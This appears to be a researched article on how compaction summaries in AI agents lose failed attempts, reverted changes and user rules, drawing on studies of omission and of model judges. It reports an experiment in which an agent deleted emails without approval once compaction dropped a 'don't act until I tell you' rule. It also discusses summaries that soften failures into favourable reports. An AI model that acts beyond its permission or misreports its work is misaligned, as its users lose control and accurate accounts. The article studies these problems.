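# Loss of failed attempts and errors when AI agents' histories are summarized

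## What happens to an agent's failed attempts when its history is summarized?

An AI agent that works on one task for hours builds up more text than its language model can take in at once. Developers usually deal with this through compaction, in which a language model summarizes the older text and the agent continues from the summary. Along with the agent's successes, the older text contains dead ends, changes that the agent made and then undid, and mistakes. If the summary omits these, the agent continues with no record that they happened.

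### Agents, trajectories and context windows

An agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and some standing instructions. The model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request for an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. Each call includes everything that went before, so the text grows with every step, and a single user instruction can set off hundreds of steps.

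A trajectory is the full, ordered record of an agent's run. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of turns, each consisting of a piece of reasoning, an action and an observation. An observation is the text an action returns, such as the contents of a file or the log of a test run. In a preliminary measurement on SWE-agent, a software engineering agent, observations made up about 84% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an average turn.

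A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. Long runs reach this limit, but problems often start earlier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a decline in a model's recall of details as its input grows, which practitioners call context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes the hard limit of the context window from a smaller effective limit, beyond which the model's reasoning gets worse than a developer would accept.

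Agents often keep their complete history on disk, and a program could in principle summarize it afresh before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated the cost of doing this with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with a window of one million tokens. For a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, a single call costs $13, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes. Most deployed agents therefore summarize once and continue from the summary, so the full history no longer reaches the model.

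### One compaction, step by step

Compaction begins when the token count crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 150,000 tokens. Inspect, the software that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes for testing models, starts compaction at 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Since the trigger depends only on length, compaction can begin while an action is still waiting for its result. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the software deletes the request for the action, and the model has to issue it again after the summary if it still needs the result.

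The program next gives the history to a model, called the summarizer, with an instruction to summarize it so that the work can continue. Some instructions explicitly require the summary to include failed approaches, while others leave that choice to the summarizer. In both Anthropic's and UK AISI's software, the summarizer is the agent's own model by default, though a developer can substitute a cheaper one.

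The program then assembles a much shorter text. Inspect keeps the original task and the standing instructions word for word and puts the summary after them. One of Anthropic's versions replaces the entire message history, so the summary has to restate the user's request as well. In Anthropic's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. Some systems also keep the latest turns unchanged. Lindenbauer and colleagues summarized 21 turns at a time and kept the ten most recent, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a similar option. OpenAI's compacted history comes back as an encrypted item that isn't intended for people to read, so a developer who wants to find out which failures are in it has to watch how the agent behaves afterwards.

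After the agent resumes, the text grows until it reaches the threshold again. The summarizer then works from the earlier summary and the turns since, without the original turns. If the earlier summary omits a failed attempt, the new one will too, unless the agent runs into the same failure again. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that a single compaction is the most favourable case for an agent. They also note that Codex warns users about a loss of accuracy after several compactions.

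A short notation makes the loss easier to state. The version here follows Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, with slightly simpler symbols. Let t be the task, a₁, a₂, … the agent's actions and o₁, o₂, … the observations that they bring back. After n steps the history is

H = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ).

The summarizer C turns it into a summary

M = C(H),

for which Chen and colleagues set a target of about a tenth of the length of H. The model then chooses the next action, aₙ₊₁, from t and M alone. (Where a system keeps recent turns, they count as part of M.) A second compaction after m steps gives

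M′ = C(M, aₙ₊₁, oₙ₊₁, …, aₘ, oₘ),

and H does not appear in it.

Suppose an agent tried something and failed in one history but never tried it in another, and both histories produce the same summary. The model receives the same input in both cases and has no basis for acting differently. It can still learn about earlier work by inspecting the files, where successful edits remain. Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives among the things that the files don't show and the summary therefore has to include.

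The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an error on line 42 of a file, changes the line and runs the tests. The long test output pushes the text over the threshold for summarizing. If the summary keeps the decision about line 42 but drops the output, the agent may lose the details of what still fails.

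### Observation masking

A program can also shorten a history without summarizing it. Observation masking replaces old observations with a placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full. In their experiments, Lindenbauer and colleagues kept the observations from the ten latest turns and masked all older ones. The only criterion is age, so no model selects what stays. Anthropic offers the same method as tool-result clearing. By default, it starts at 100,000 input tokens and removes the oldest tool results, but keeps the tool calls and the three latest results.

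Masking removes the error message from a failed attempt but keeps the command that made the bad change and the agent's comment on what went wrong. A summary replaces all three, so the agent has only what the summarizer wrote about them. Some forms of masking remove more. According to UK AISI, the one in Inspect clears the model's reasoning from older turns before it removes any results. Once the results are removed too, a command can stay in the text with no record of how it turned out. Masking also only slows the growth of the text. Reasoning and actions keep accumulating, so a long enough run will need a more drastic method.

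### An invented example

In this invented example, a program exports reports from a database, and one automated test of the export fails because a database connection times out after 5 seconds. An agent has to make the test pass.

In attempt A, the agent raises the time limit from 5 to 30 seconds. The test still fails, but later. A slow connection would probably have arrived within 30 seconds, so the program seems to run out of free connections. The agent sets the limit back to 5 seconds.

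In attempt B, the agent replaces the connection pool, a fixed set of open connections that parts of the program use as needed, with one from another library. Eleven other tests break because they rely on details of the old pool, and the agent restores the source files. But during the attempt it also lowered the maximum number of connections from 20 to 5 in a local settings file. The restore command does not affect that file, so the maximum stays at 5.

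The agent then opens a log, finds a line about a refused connection and concludes that the database server is down. Several steps later it notices that the line is from the previous day and drops the idea.

In attempt C, the agent finds a function that opens a connection but never closes it if an error occurs, and adds the code to close it. The test now passes on its own, but it still fails in about one in five full test runs, where many tests use the database at the same time. The remaining failures come from attempt B, because the tests together need more than five connections.

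Now the history reaches the threshold, and the summarizer writes:

> The task is to make the export test pass. It failed because the export function did not close its database connection after an error. The fix is in export.py. The test now passes on its own but still times out occasionally in the full test run. The next step is to find the cause of the remaining timeouts.

Every sentence of this summary is true and supported by the trajectory, so researchers would call it faithful. But it is far from complete, because it lacks information the agent needs to continue. The table lists what is missing.

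| What the agent tried | How it ended | Why | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer time limit (attempt A) | The test still failed | The program ran out of connections; they were not slow | Nothing |
| A new connection pool (attempt B) | The agent undid the change | Eleven other tests relied on the old pool | A maximum of 5 connections instead of 20 |
| The theory that the server was down | The agent dropped it | The log line was a day old | Nothing |

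### Four things a summary can lose

The table's columns are four separate pieces of information, and a summary can lose any of them while it keeps others.

The summary above doesn't show that the agent tried anything before attempt C. An agent that continues from it faces occasional timeouts and may raise the time limit, since that is an obvious response to a timeout and was the agent's first idea last time.

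Another summary might list the attempts without their outcome: "Raised the time limit, installed a new connection pool, closed the leaking connection." This reads as a list of completed work. The agent could then assume that the limit is 30 seconds and the new pool is in place, and look for the fault in code that no longer exists.

A summary can record that an attempt failed but omit the reason. "A longer time limit did not help" is enough to prevent an exact repetition of attempt A. It does little to prevent similar attempts, such as having the program ask for a connection three times in a row, which would fail because there are still no free connections. Knowing the reason also helps the agent recognize when an abandoned idea is worth trying again. Attempt B failed eleven tests, and if somebody rewrites those tests, the new pool may be a good solution.

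The lasting effects of an attempt are perhaps the easiest part to overlook. The sentence "Tried a new connection pool and reverted it because eleven other tests broke" includes the attempt, the outcome and the reason, and it implies that everything is back as it was. However, the value of 5 is still in the settings file. The agent could find it by opening the file, but the summary gives it no reason to do so.

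All of these are omissions, because the summary lacks information that the history contains and the agent needs. A summary can also distort information by keeping it in a changed form. If the history had reached the summarization threshold a few steps earlier, before the agent noticed the date in the log, the summary might have presented the agent's mistaken guess that the database server was down as an established fact, and the agent would then never have corrected it.

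### Two questions for the evidence

An invented example can show how failures might disappear, but it is not evidence that they do. Finding out whether summaries lose failures more often than successes requires counting both, because a summary a tenth as long as its source leaves out much of each. Even if the rates were equal, a lost failure could be harder to recover. The repair in export.py is still in the file if the summary omits it, but attempt A left no trace outside the history.

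Some of these losses matter more to the agent's work than others. Repeating attempt A would take only a minute or two in a run of several hours, but never finding the value of 5 could keep the agent from finishing the task. In some runs the loss might even help, if the old errors would otherwise have led the model to make more of them.

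## What does research on summarization say about what gets left out?

Researchers began studying omissions in summaries of chat conversations, meetings, novels, medical consultations and scientific papers well before agents summarized their own work. None of these sources is an agent trajectory, so the omission rates below do not measure how often summaries of agents' histories leave out failed attempts. Other findings apply better to agents, especially those on why a missing fact is so hard to notice.

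### Faithful but incomplete

Here is an invented note from a medical consultation:

> The patient has had a painful skin infection on her left leg for three days. She has no fever. She will start an antibiotic today and come back if the redness spreads.

Suppose that all of this is true, but the patient also mentioned an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note omits it. A doctor who relies on the note could prescribe clindamycin. Checking each sentence of the note against the conversation would not reveal the omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested automated checkers on notes from which they had removed a single fact, which in one note was an allergy to clindamycin.

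Two fractions make the difference explicit:

faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

completeness = needed facts that the summary contains ÷ all needed facts in the source

A summary of one true sentence scores 1 on faithfulness but may score close to 0 on completeness. A copy of the entire source scores 1 on both, so completeness is only a problem when the summary has to be short.

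Measuring completeness also requires deciding which facts the reader needs, and opinions on this differ a good deal. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, although the pair of models and the set of details had also changed. Summarizers given no guidance on what matters in an agent's history may likewise disagree about which details are important.

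### Dialogues and novels, 2022 to 2024

*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) examined what six models left out when they summarized dialogues from five public collections, including emails and meetings. The models were all tiny by current standards. Each dialogue came with a reference summary written by a person. A program found the utterances whose words best matched the reference, then those that best matched the model's summary. It marked an utterance as omitted if the reference drew on it but the model's summary did so only partly or not at all. Three annotators checked a sample of 1,000 results and accepted about 95% of them.

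Even the better models omitted something in at least 70% of their summaries, and in close to 90% for two of the collections. However, a single missing word could count as an omission. In one dialogue, two friends worry that a third is depressed, and one of them offers to ask a psychologist she knows. In the model's summary, she asks "her friend" for advice, which counts as an omission because the word "psychologist" is missing. So the 70% is the share of summaries with any loss at all, which is much larger than the share of information lost.

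The method also treats the human summary as complete. Fox and colleagues later compared 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Counting omissions against such references misses any fact that the human writer also left out.

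Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, had readers evaluate summaries of novels without using reference summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024, which were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have learned about them in training. Five models summarized each novel, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim against the book and then commented on the summary as a whole, which took each reader about 11 hours per book. Kim and colleagues sorted the comments by type of complaint and found that 33.3% to 65.4% of the summaries, depending on the model, lacked key events.

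| Model | Claims that readers judged faithful | Summaries that readers faulted for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% |

Nine in ten claims in Claude 3 Opus's book summaries were accurate, but readers found important material missing from half of the summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally faithful, but the share of their summaries with omissions differed by 15 percentage points. The omission figures may be too low because readers wrote general comments instead of checking each book fact by fact.

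These models are all out of date now, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with their successors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, even though they were shorter relative to their sources. On coherence, the raters preferred GPT-5.4 and Claude. The raters judged informativeness rather than counting omissions, so we can't tell from their scores how far omission rates have fallen since 2024. The results do suggest that a summary's fluency is a poor guide to how much it contains.

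Omissions also remain common in commercial software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of such notes from 2024 and 2025, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In their own companion study of three commercial products, 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure of any kind. The largest group of failures was missing or incorrect allergy and medication information.

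### Why a missing fact is hard to detect

Checking a claim in a summary means looking for support in the source, which isn't always easy. The best automatic checker that Kim and colleagues built was given most or all of the novel and still did poorly at identifying false claims (an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect). But when a claim is false, there is at least a specific statement to compare with the source.

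Nothing in the summary shows where a fact was omitted, so the checker has to begin with the source, work out which facts matter and look for each of them in the summary. The effort depends on the length of the source, which for an agent can be fifty times as long as the summary.

Language models have trouble noticing missing text even when they can compare the edited version with the original. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues that gives models both versions of a document. Models had F1 scores of 86% to 99.5% for finding inserted text in some domains, but their scores fell by an average of 57% when they had to find deleted text. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate pieces of text to each other, because attention works on tokens in the input and a deletion leaves no token behind. When they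 marked each deletion with a placeholder, the models recovered much of the loss.

Someone checking a summary can't use this remedy, because they would have to know where the gap is to place the marker. Observation masking does leave a placeholder in an agent's history, so the agent can see that a command once had an output, whereas an ordinary summary doesn't mark where a failed attempt was left out.

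### Model judges and clinical notes

Companies often check summaries with a model judge, a second language model that reads the source and the summary and flags problems. Fox and colleagues, who use one in their own product, measured how well such judges detect omissions in clinical notes. They extracted a list of facts from each consultation's transcript and repaired the reference note until it matched the list. Then they made flawed copies, 293 with a fact missing and 202 with a detail added or changed.

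The first measure is how often a judge scores the flawed copy lower than the clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight simple judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The second measure is closer to practice, where no clean copy exists and the judge must decide whether to flag a single note. Among the designs that gave a numerical score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that chance could easily explain.

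The instructions for the judge from the researchers' own product included the line "omissions are NOT errors", so the researchers tested that judge with three versions of its instructions to see whether the wording was the problem.

| Wording of the instructions | Flawed copy scored lower | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the line that omissions are not errors | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
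| The line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| The line deleted and an instruction to report omissions added | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line did not help. The explicit instruction nearly doubled the number of omissions the judge caught, compared with deletion alone, without causing extra false alarms. But the judge still passed three quarters of the incomplete notes and flagged one in eight clean notes.

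Changing the procedure worked better than any change of wording. In the new procedure, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, so it doesn't have to search for unspecified omissions. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps at once, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, so it still missed almost two thirds of the incomplete notes.

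The simple judges did poorly partly because the researchers, to keep costs realistic, made them answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the single prompt improved from 0.55 to 0.67 on the first measure. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which can't run without reasoning, caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. It too was much better at catching additions and alterations than omissions. People may not share this imbalance. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

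This result depends very little on medicine. A judge that has to say whether a summary leaves out anything from an agent's trajectory faces the same open-ended question, and would probably also do better with a list to check against. For the failing export test, the list might include the longer time limit, the new connection pool and the setting that stayed at 5. Such a list may be easier to make than a clinical one, since a trajectory records every action and its result separately.

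### Testing a summary by changing its source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring whether the summary still fits, rather than by searching the summary. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that are identical except that one contains a chosen fact and the other lacks it. In one pair, the first summary has "nearly three quarters of primary schools" doing well and the second has only "a large share".

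The method starts from a fact that somebody has already chosen, and finds it in the source. It then replaces that fact with another of the same kind, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and leaves the rest of the source alone. Next, a language model reads the original source, followed by the finished summary. The model doesn't write anything. It only assigns a probability to each token of the summary, given the source and the tokens so far. For a source X and a summary S with tokens s₁ to s_T, the average log-probability is

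ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

The same model then reads the altered source X′ with the same summary, and the method takes the difference:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

If the summary contains "three quarters", it fits the altered source less well, and Δ is large. If it contains only "a large share", it fits both sources about equally, and Δ is near zero. Since one replacement might be an odd choice, the method uses up to three and averages the results. A low average is evidence that the summary omits the fact.

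The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

Control tests showed that the method responds to the particular fact being changed. When Karkehabadi and colleagues shuffled the replacements, so that each summary got a change meant for another, the score dropped to about 0.54. Deleting an unrelated passage also gave a score near chance, while deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it. But the method also responds to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source, which hardly alters the meaning, was enough to make the wrong summary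 look incomplete. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, the score fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, not far above chance. The test set was also small, with 80 pairs, and 12 of them had construction defects, although excluding those made little difference.

For agents, the main obstacle is that someone must first choose which fact to check. The method could check whether a summary mentions a known dead end, but it can't identify which dead ends matter. It may also be weakest on the reasons for decisions, where an agent would need it most. With a single replacement, it scored 0.888 on quantities and 0.719 on reasons, but these groups had only 20 and 24 pairs, so the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, a missing reason for a failure would be harder to detect than a missing number.

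### Whether summaries lean towards good news

For failed attempts, it also matters whether summaries drop negative events more than positive ones. The most direct evidence that they do comes from interviews about people's lives. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarize 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology students read eight of the interviews in full and commented on the summaries. They repeatedly noted that the models omitted or played down painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and the summary of another did not mention the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had spoken about at length. The researchers concluded that the models shift towards an "overly positive framing".

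This evidence has limits. The prompt asked the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values, which encourages an uplifting summary. Subbiah and colleagues point out that training that discourages models from discussing abuse may explain the last example. They also asked the students directly about omissions, but excluded the answers from the analysis because the students had misunderstood which part of the interview the summaries covered, so the study has comments about omissions but no omission rate. One of their examples also shows the opposite pattern. A man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction, and the summary presented his entire life as one of addiction.

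In larger samples, summaries seem to shift towards a neutral tone more than a positive one. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 21% of cases depending on the model, while only about 2% went from neutral to positive. Among the news interviews, 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral and 7% to 9% from neutral to negative. The result for reviews probably depends partly on the material, since a collection with many positive reviews offers more chances to lose a positive tone.

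A neutral tone in an agent's summary can be harmful if it turns "this broke eleven tests" into "explored a new connection pool". But research on summaries of other texts has not established a general preference for good news, and showing that agents have one would require evidence from their own summaries.

### Lost qualifications

There is stronger evidence that a summary can keep a finding but drop the limits on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about particular people into statements about a whole category, past tense into present tense, or descriptions into recommendations. One study in their sample found that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood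 sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for such patients.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Across the models tested, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

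Not all the models showed this tendency. Summaries by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and the request for accuracy seemed to help with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to newer models.

Many statements in an agent's history have limits that matter. In a summary, "restarting the server made the test pass once" could become "restarting the server fixes the test", which would make a failed attempt look like a solution. A failure could also be overstated, if "the new pool broke eleven tests that relied on the old one" becomes "the new pool does not work". Peters and Chin-Yee did not study such cases, but these changes in wording are of the same kind as those they found, so it is reasonable to look for them.

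### Which part of the source a summary neglects

A summary can also draw too heavily on one part of its source. Alessa and colleagues divided each review and interview into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. On average, the summaries were closest to the first third, though the differences were small. In 4% to 8% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle third.

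For novels, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus put too much weight on the ending. In the dialogues that Zou and colleagues studied, the omitted utterances came from all positions, with no visible pattern. These differences could come from the models, the length of the texts or the way people write reviews and novels. An agent's run differs from all of these texts, and many systems keep its latest turns word for word. The studies therefore give no good basis for predicting whether an early dead end is more likely to disappear than a later one.

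## Why might a summary keep successes and drop failures?

An agent's summary differs from summaries of interviews, reviews and novels, which don't show a general preference for good news. It has to let the agent continue its work, and the model that writes it has usually done that work itself. At least five features of this situation could lead it to omit failed attempts. They may all operate at once, but they would produce different patterns of loss.

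| Possible explanation | What it predicts | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction covers progress and next steps, not failures | More failures survive if the instruction names them | Partly tested, on users' rules |
| The summarizer keeps what the next step needs | A failure survives while it blocks the work and disappears once the agent moves on | Indirect support, from users' rules |
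| Successful work stays in files, while a reverted change leaves little trace | After a compaction, the agent can recover its successes but not its failures | Indirect support, from task scores |
| Each new summary builds on the previous one | Losses grow with the number of compactions | Measured, on users' rules |
| Models have learned to write favourable reports | Failures disappear or sound milder even when the instruction names them | Conjecture |

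Most of the evidence comes from studies of the rules that users give to agents, such as an instruction not to change a certain file. These rules resemble records of failed attempts because both identify something the agent should avoid, and the agent can carry on without noticing that either is missing. However, the studies don't report how often failed attempts are lost.

### The wording of the instruction

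If a summarizer's instructions mention only progress and next steps, it could follow them perfectly and still omit every failed attempt. Several developers' summarization instructions, or descriptions of them, are public.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reprints Codex's summarization prompt. The prompt covers current progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining work, and any data the next model needs, but it does not mention errors. When the agent resumes, Codex introduces the summary with an instruction to build on the earlier work and "avoid duplicating work". The model can do this only for work that the summary includes.

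In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a similar instruction in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. That instruction also covers the reasons for important technical decisions, so the summary could include a rejected alternative. The default instruction in Anthropic's compaction service gives the summarizer more discretion, telling it to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

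Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the exception. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, its summaries keep errors and how the agent fixed them, along with the user's requests, the relevant files and the pending tasks.

| Agent or service | What the summary should contain | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining work, critical data | No mention |
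| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues ran it | Past and current work, files, next steps, constraints, decisions and reasons | No mention |
| Anthropic's compaction service | Anything helpful, such as the state, next steps and learnings | Only as part of "learnings" |
| Claude Code | Requests, technical concepts, files and code, errors, pending tasks, current work | Errors and their fixes |

Even the Claude Code wording, which covers errors with fixes, fits mistakes the agent repaired better than ideas it abandoned. In the invented example of the failing export test, the agent abandoned the longer time limit instead of repairing it. An unofficial analysis, *Claude Code Context Management Research*, lists another section of the summary for solved problems and ongoing troubleshooting, but an abandoned idea doesn't fit there either.

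Google's *Gemini CLI core* describes history compression in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, as designed to be "lossless in terms of the information conveyed". This states an aim without listing what the summary should contain, and a much shorter text is unlikely to achieve it.

It would be easy to ask for failures directly. An older Anthropic instruction, since deprecated in favour of the company's compaction service, asked for the approaches that did not work and the reasons. Developers who use the service can restore such a request by writing their own instruction, which Anthropic recommends when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. But a custom instruction replaces the default completely. One of Anthropic's examples focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copies it loses even the default's word "learnings". UK AISI says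 that developers using Inspect can instead add instructions to the standard prompt.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording matters for users' rules. They wrote 15 rules and inserted each into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens. A third of the histories were chats, a third came from agents using tools and a third from agents doing long web research. They then shortened the histories with several methods, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there. On average, the methods kept 17% of the rules. Two of them, which select or trim text without writing a summary, kept almost none.

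Two general-purpose instructions for writing summaries gave different results with the same model. In the tool-use and research histories, summaries written with an instruction from an agent program called Pi kept on average 14.5 percentage points more of the rules than those written with one from Anthropic. In the chats, Anthropic's instruction did better by 1.3 points. An instruction that targeted rules improved retention further, but the chat summaries still kept fewer than 40% of them.

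Wang and colleagues got better results when they separated the two jobs. A small model read each user message separately and copied any rule into a list, which the software attached to the finished summary. This kept more than 90% of the rules in all three kinds of history.

The OpenCode instruction explicitly calls for constraints "that should persist", but the summaries that Salle and colleagues examined often lacked them. So the wording of an instruction affects what a summary keeps, but asking for something does not guarantee that it will be included. If failures are lost in the same way as constraints, adding them to the instruction would help, but many would still be left out.

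### What the next step needs

A summarizer focused on finishing the task might drop failed attempts whatever its instructions, because the next step seldom depends on those attempts. Salle and colleagues suggest this is why their summaries lost rules. An agent can continue without a rule, but it needs the rule to continue correctly.

The explanation implies that a failure should stay in the summary while it blocks the work, since it determines what the agent does next. The invented summary of the export test keeps the occasional timeouts for this reason. It omits the longer time limit because the agent has moved on.

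Salle and colleagues studied what real summaries lose, using 44 coding sessions with at least one compaction each from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction and that still applied, and a model judge checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints.

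Loss rates varied widely by category. The summaries lost 6 of 96 feature requirements (6.2%), which specify what to build, but 14 of 39 process instructions (35.9%), such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may change or do. A second judge from another model family found more losses overall (24.5%, compared with 19%), but feature requirements again had the lowest loss rate.

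We would expect this pattern if summarizers keep what the next step needs. However, unlike the other groups, feature requirements are also implemented in the agent's code, which may make them easier to restate for a summarizer that has just seen the code. The figures therefore can't separate the explanation about the next step's needs from the one about files.

These summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints, while those of Wang and colleagues kept 17% on average, but the studies differ in almost every respect. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models and inserted rules into unrelated histories. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, whose summaries, according to the unofficial analysis, have a section for every message from the user. If that is right, it is more surprising that they lost over a third of the scope exclusions.

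An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a summary can keep a goal but lose the condition on it. They had an agent review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, when its history was summarized. A scripted message then told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the rule. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which wrongly made deletion the clear next step. When the rule was repeated after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions.

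Yang and colleagues select original messages from the history instead of summarizing it, partly based on how much attention the model gave each one while working. They examined 64 transitions between user turns in eight coding sessions, using an open model, Qwen3-Coder. When the selection was limited to a tenth of the history, the messages that had received the most attention in one turn contained about 68% of the names of files, functions and other items that the next turn reused, with rarer names counting more. A selection made with knowledge of the next turn reached 71%, so attention is a good guide to what the agent will use.

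Usefulness for the next step is a poor guide to what the agent should remember. Ranking by it left out about 37% of the users' messages, even when there was room for all of them. It also left out 28% of the records of the latest edit to each file, and many of those edits were presumably successful. This ranking may therefore drop anything finished, whether or not it worked.

The next step can also change after the summary is written. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent searched for some functions early, and their method left the search out for seven user turns. In the eighth, the user asked about those functions. The method could bring the search back because it keeps the full history in storage. A summarizer that had dropped the search could not have restored it.

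### What remains in files

Successful edits stay in the files and reverted ones don't, so the agent can end up knowing more about its successes than about its failures even if the summary is balanced. Someone who compared only the summary with the history would miss this.

Files could also affect what the summary keeps. An agent repeatedly opens, edits and tests working code, so this code appears in the history many times, while a reverted change may appear only once. Repetition does seem to make information more likely to be kept. When Wang and colleagues inserted the same rule at several points in a history, more summaries kept it, although the benefit levelled off at about 30 turns. They also examined 126 rules already present in real coding tasks, which the agents had sometimes restated as they worked. A method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5% of these rules, compared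 with at most 0.4% of the inserted ones.

The main evidence on recovery comes from three benchmarks that Salle and colleagues ran in OpenCode. In PaperBench, an agent reimplements a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per task and setting. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context window to trigger a compaction, so its results provide little evidence about recovery.

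The first experiment varied how often the agents had to compact. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run on average and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. With a threshold of 380,000, no model averaged more than about two compactions. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, but did not fall on ProgramBench, where almost all of the agent's progress is in files. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

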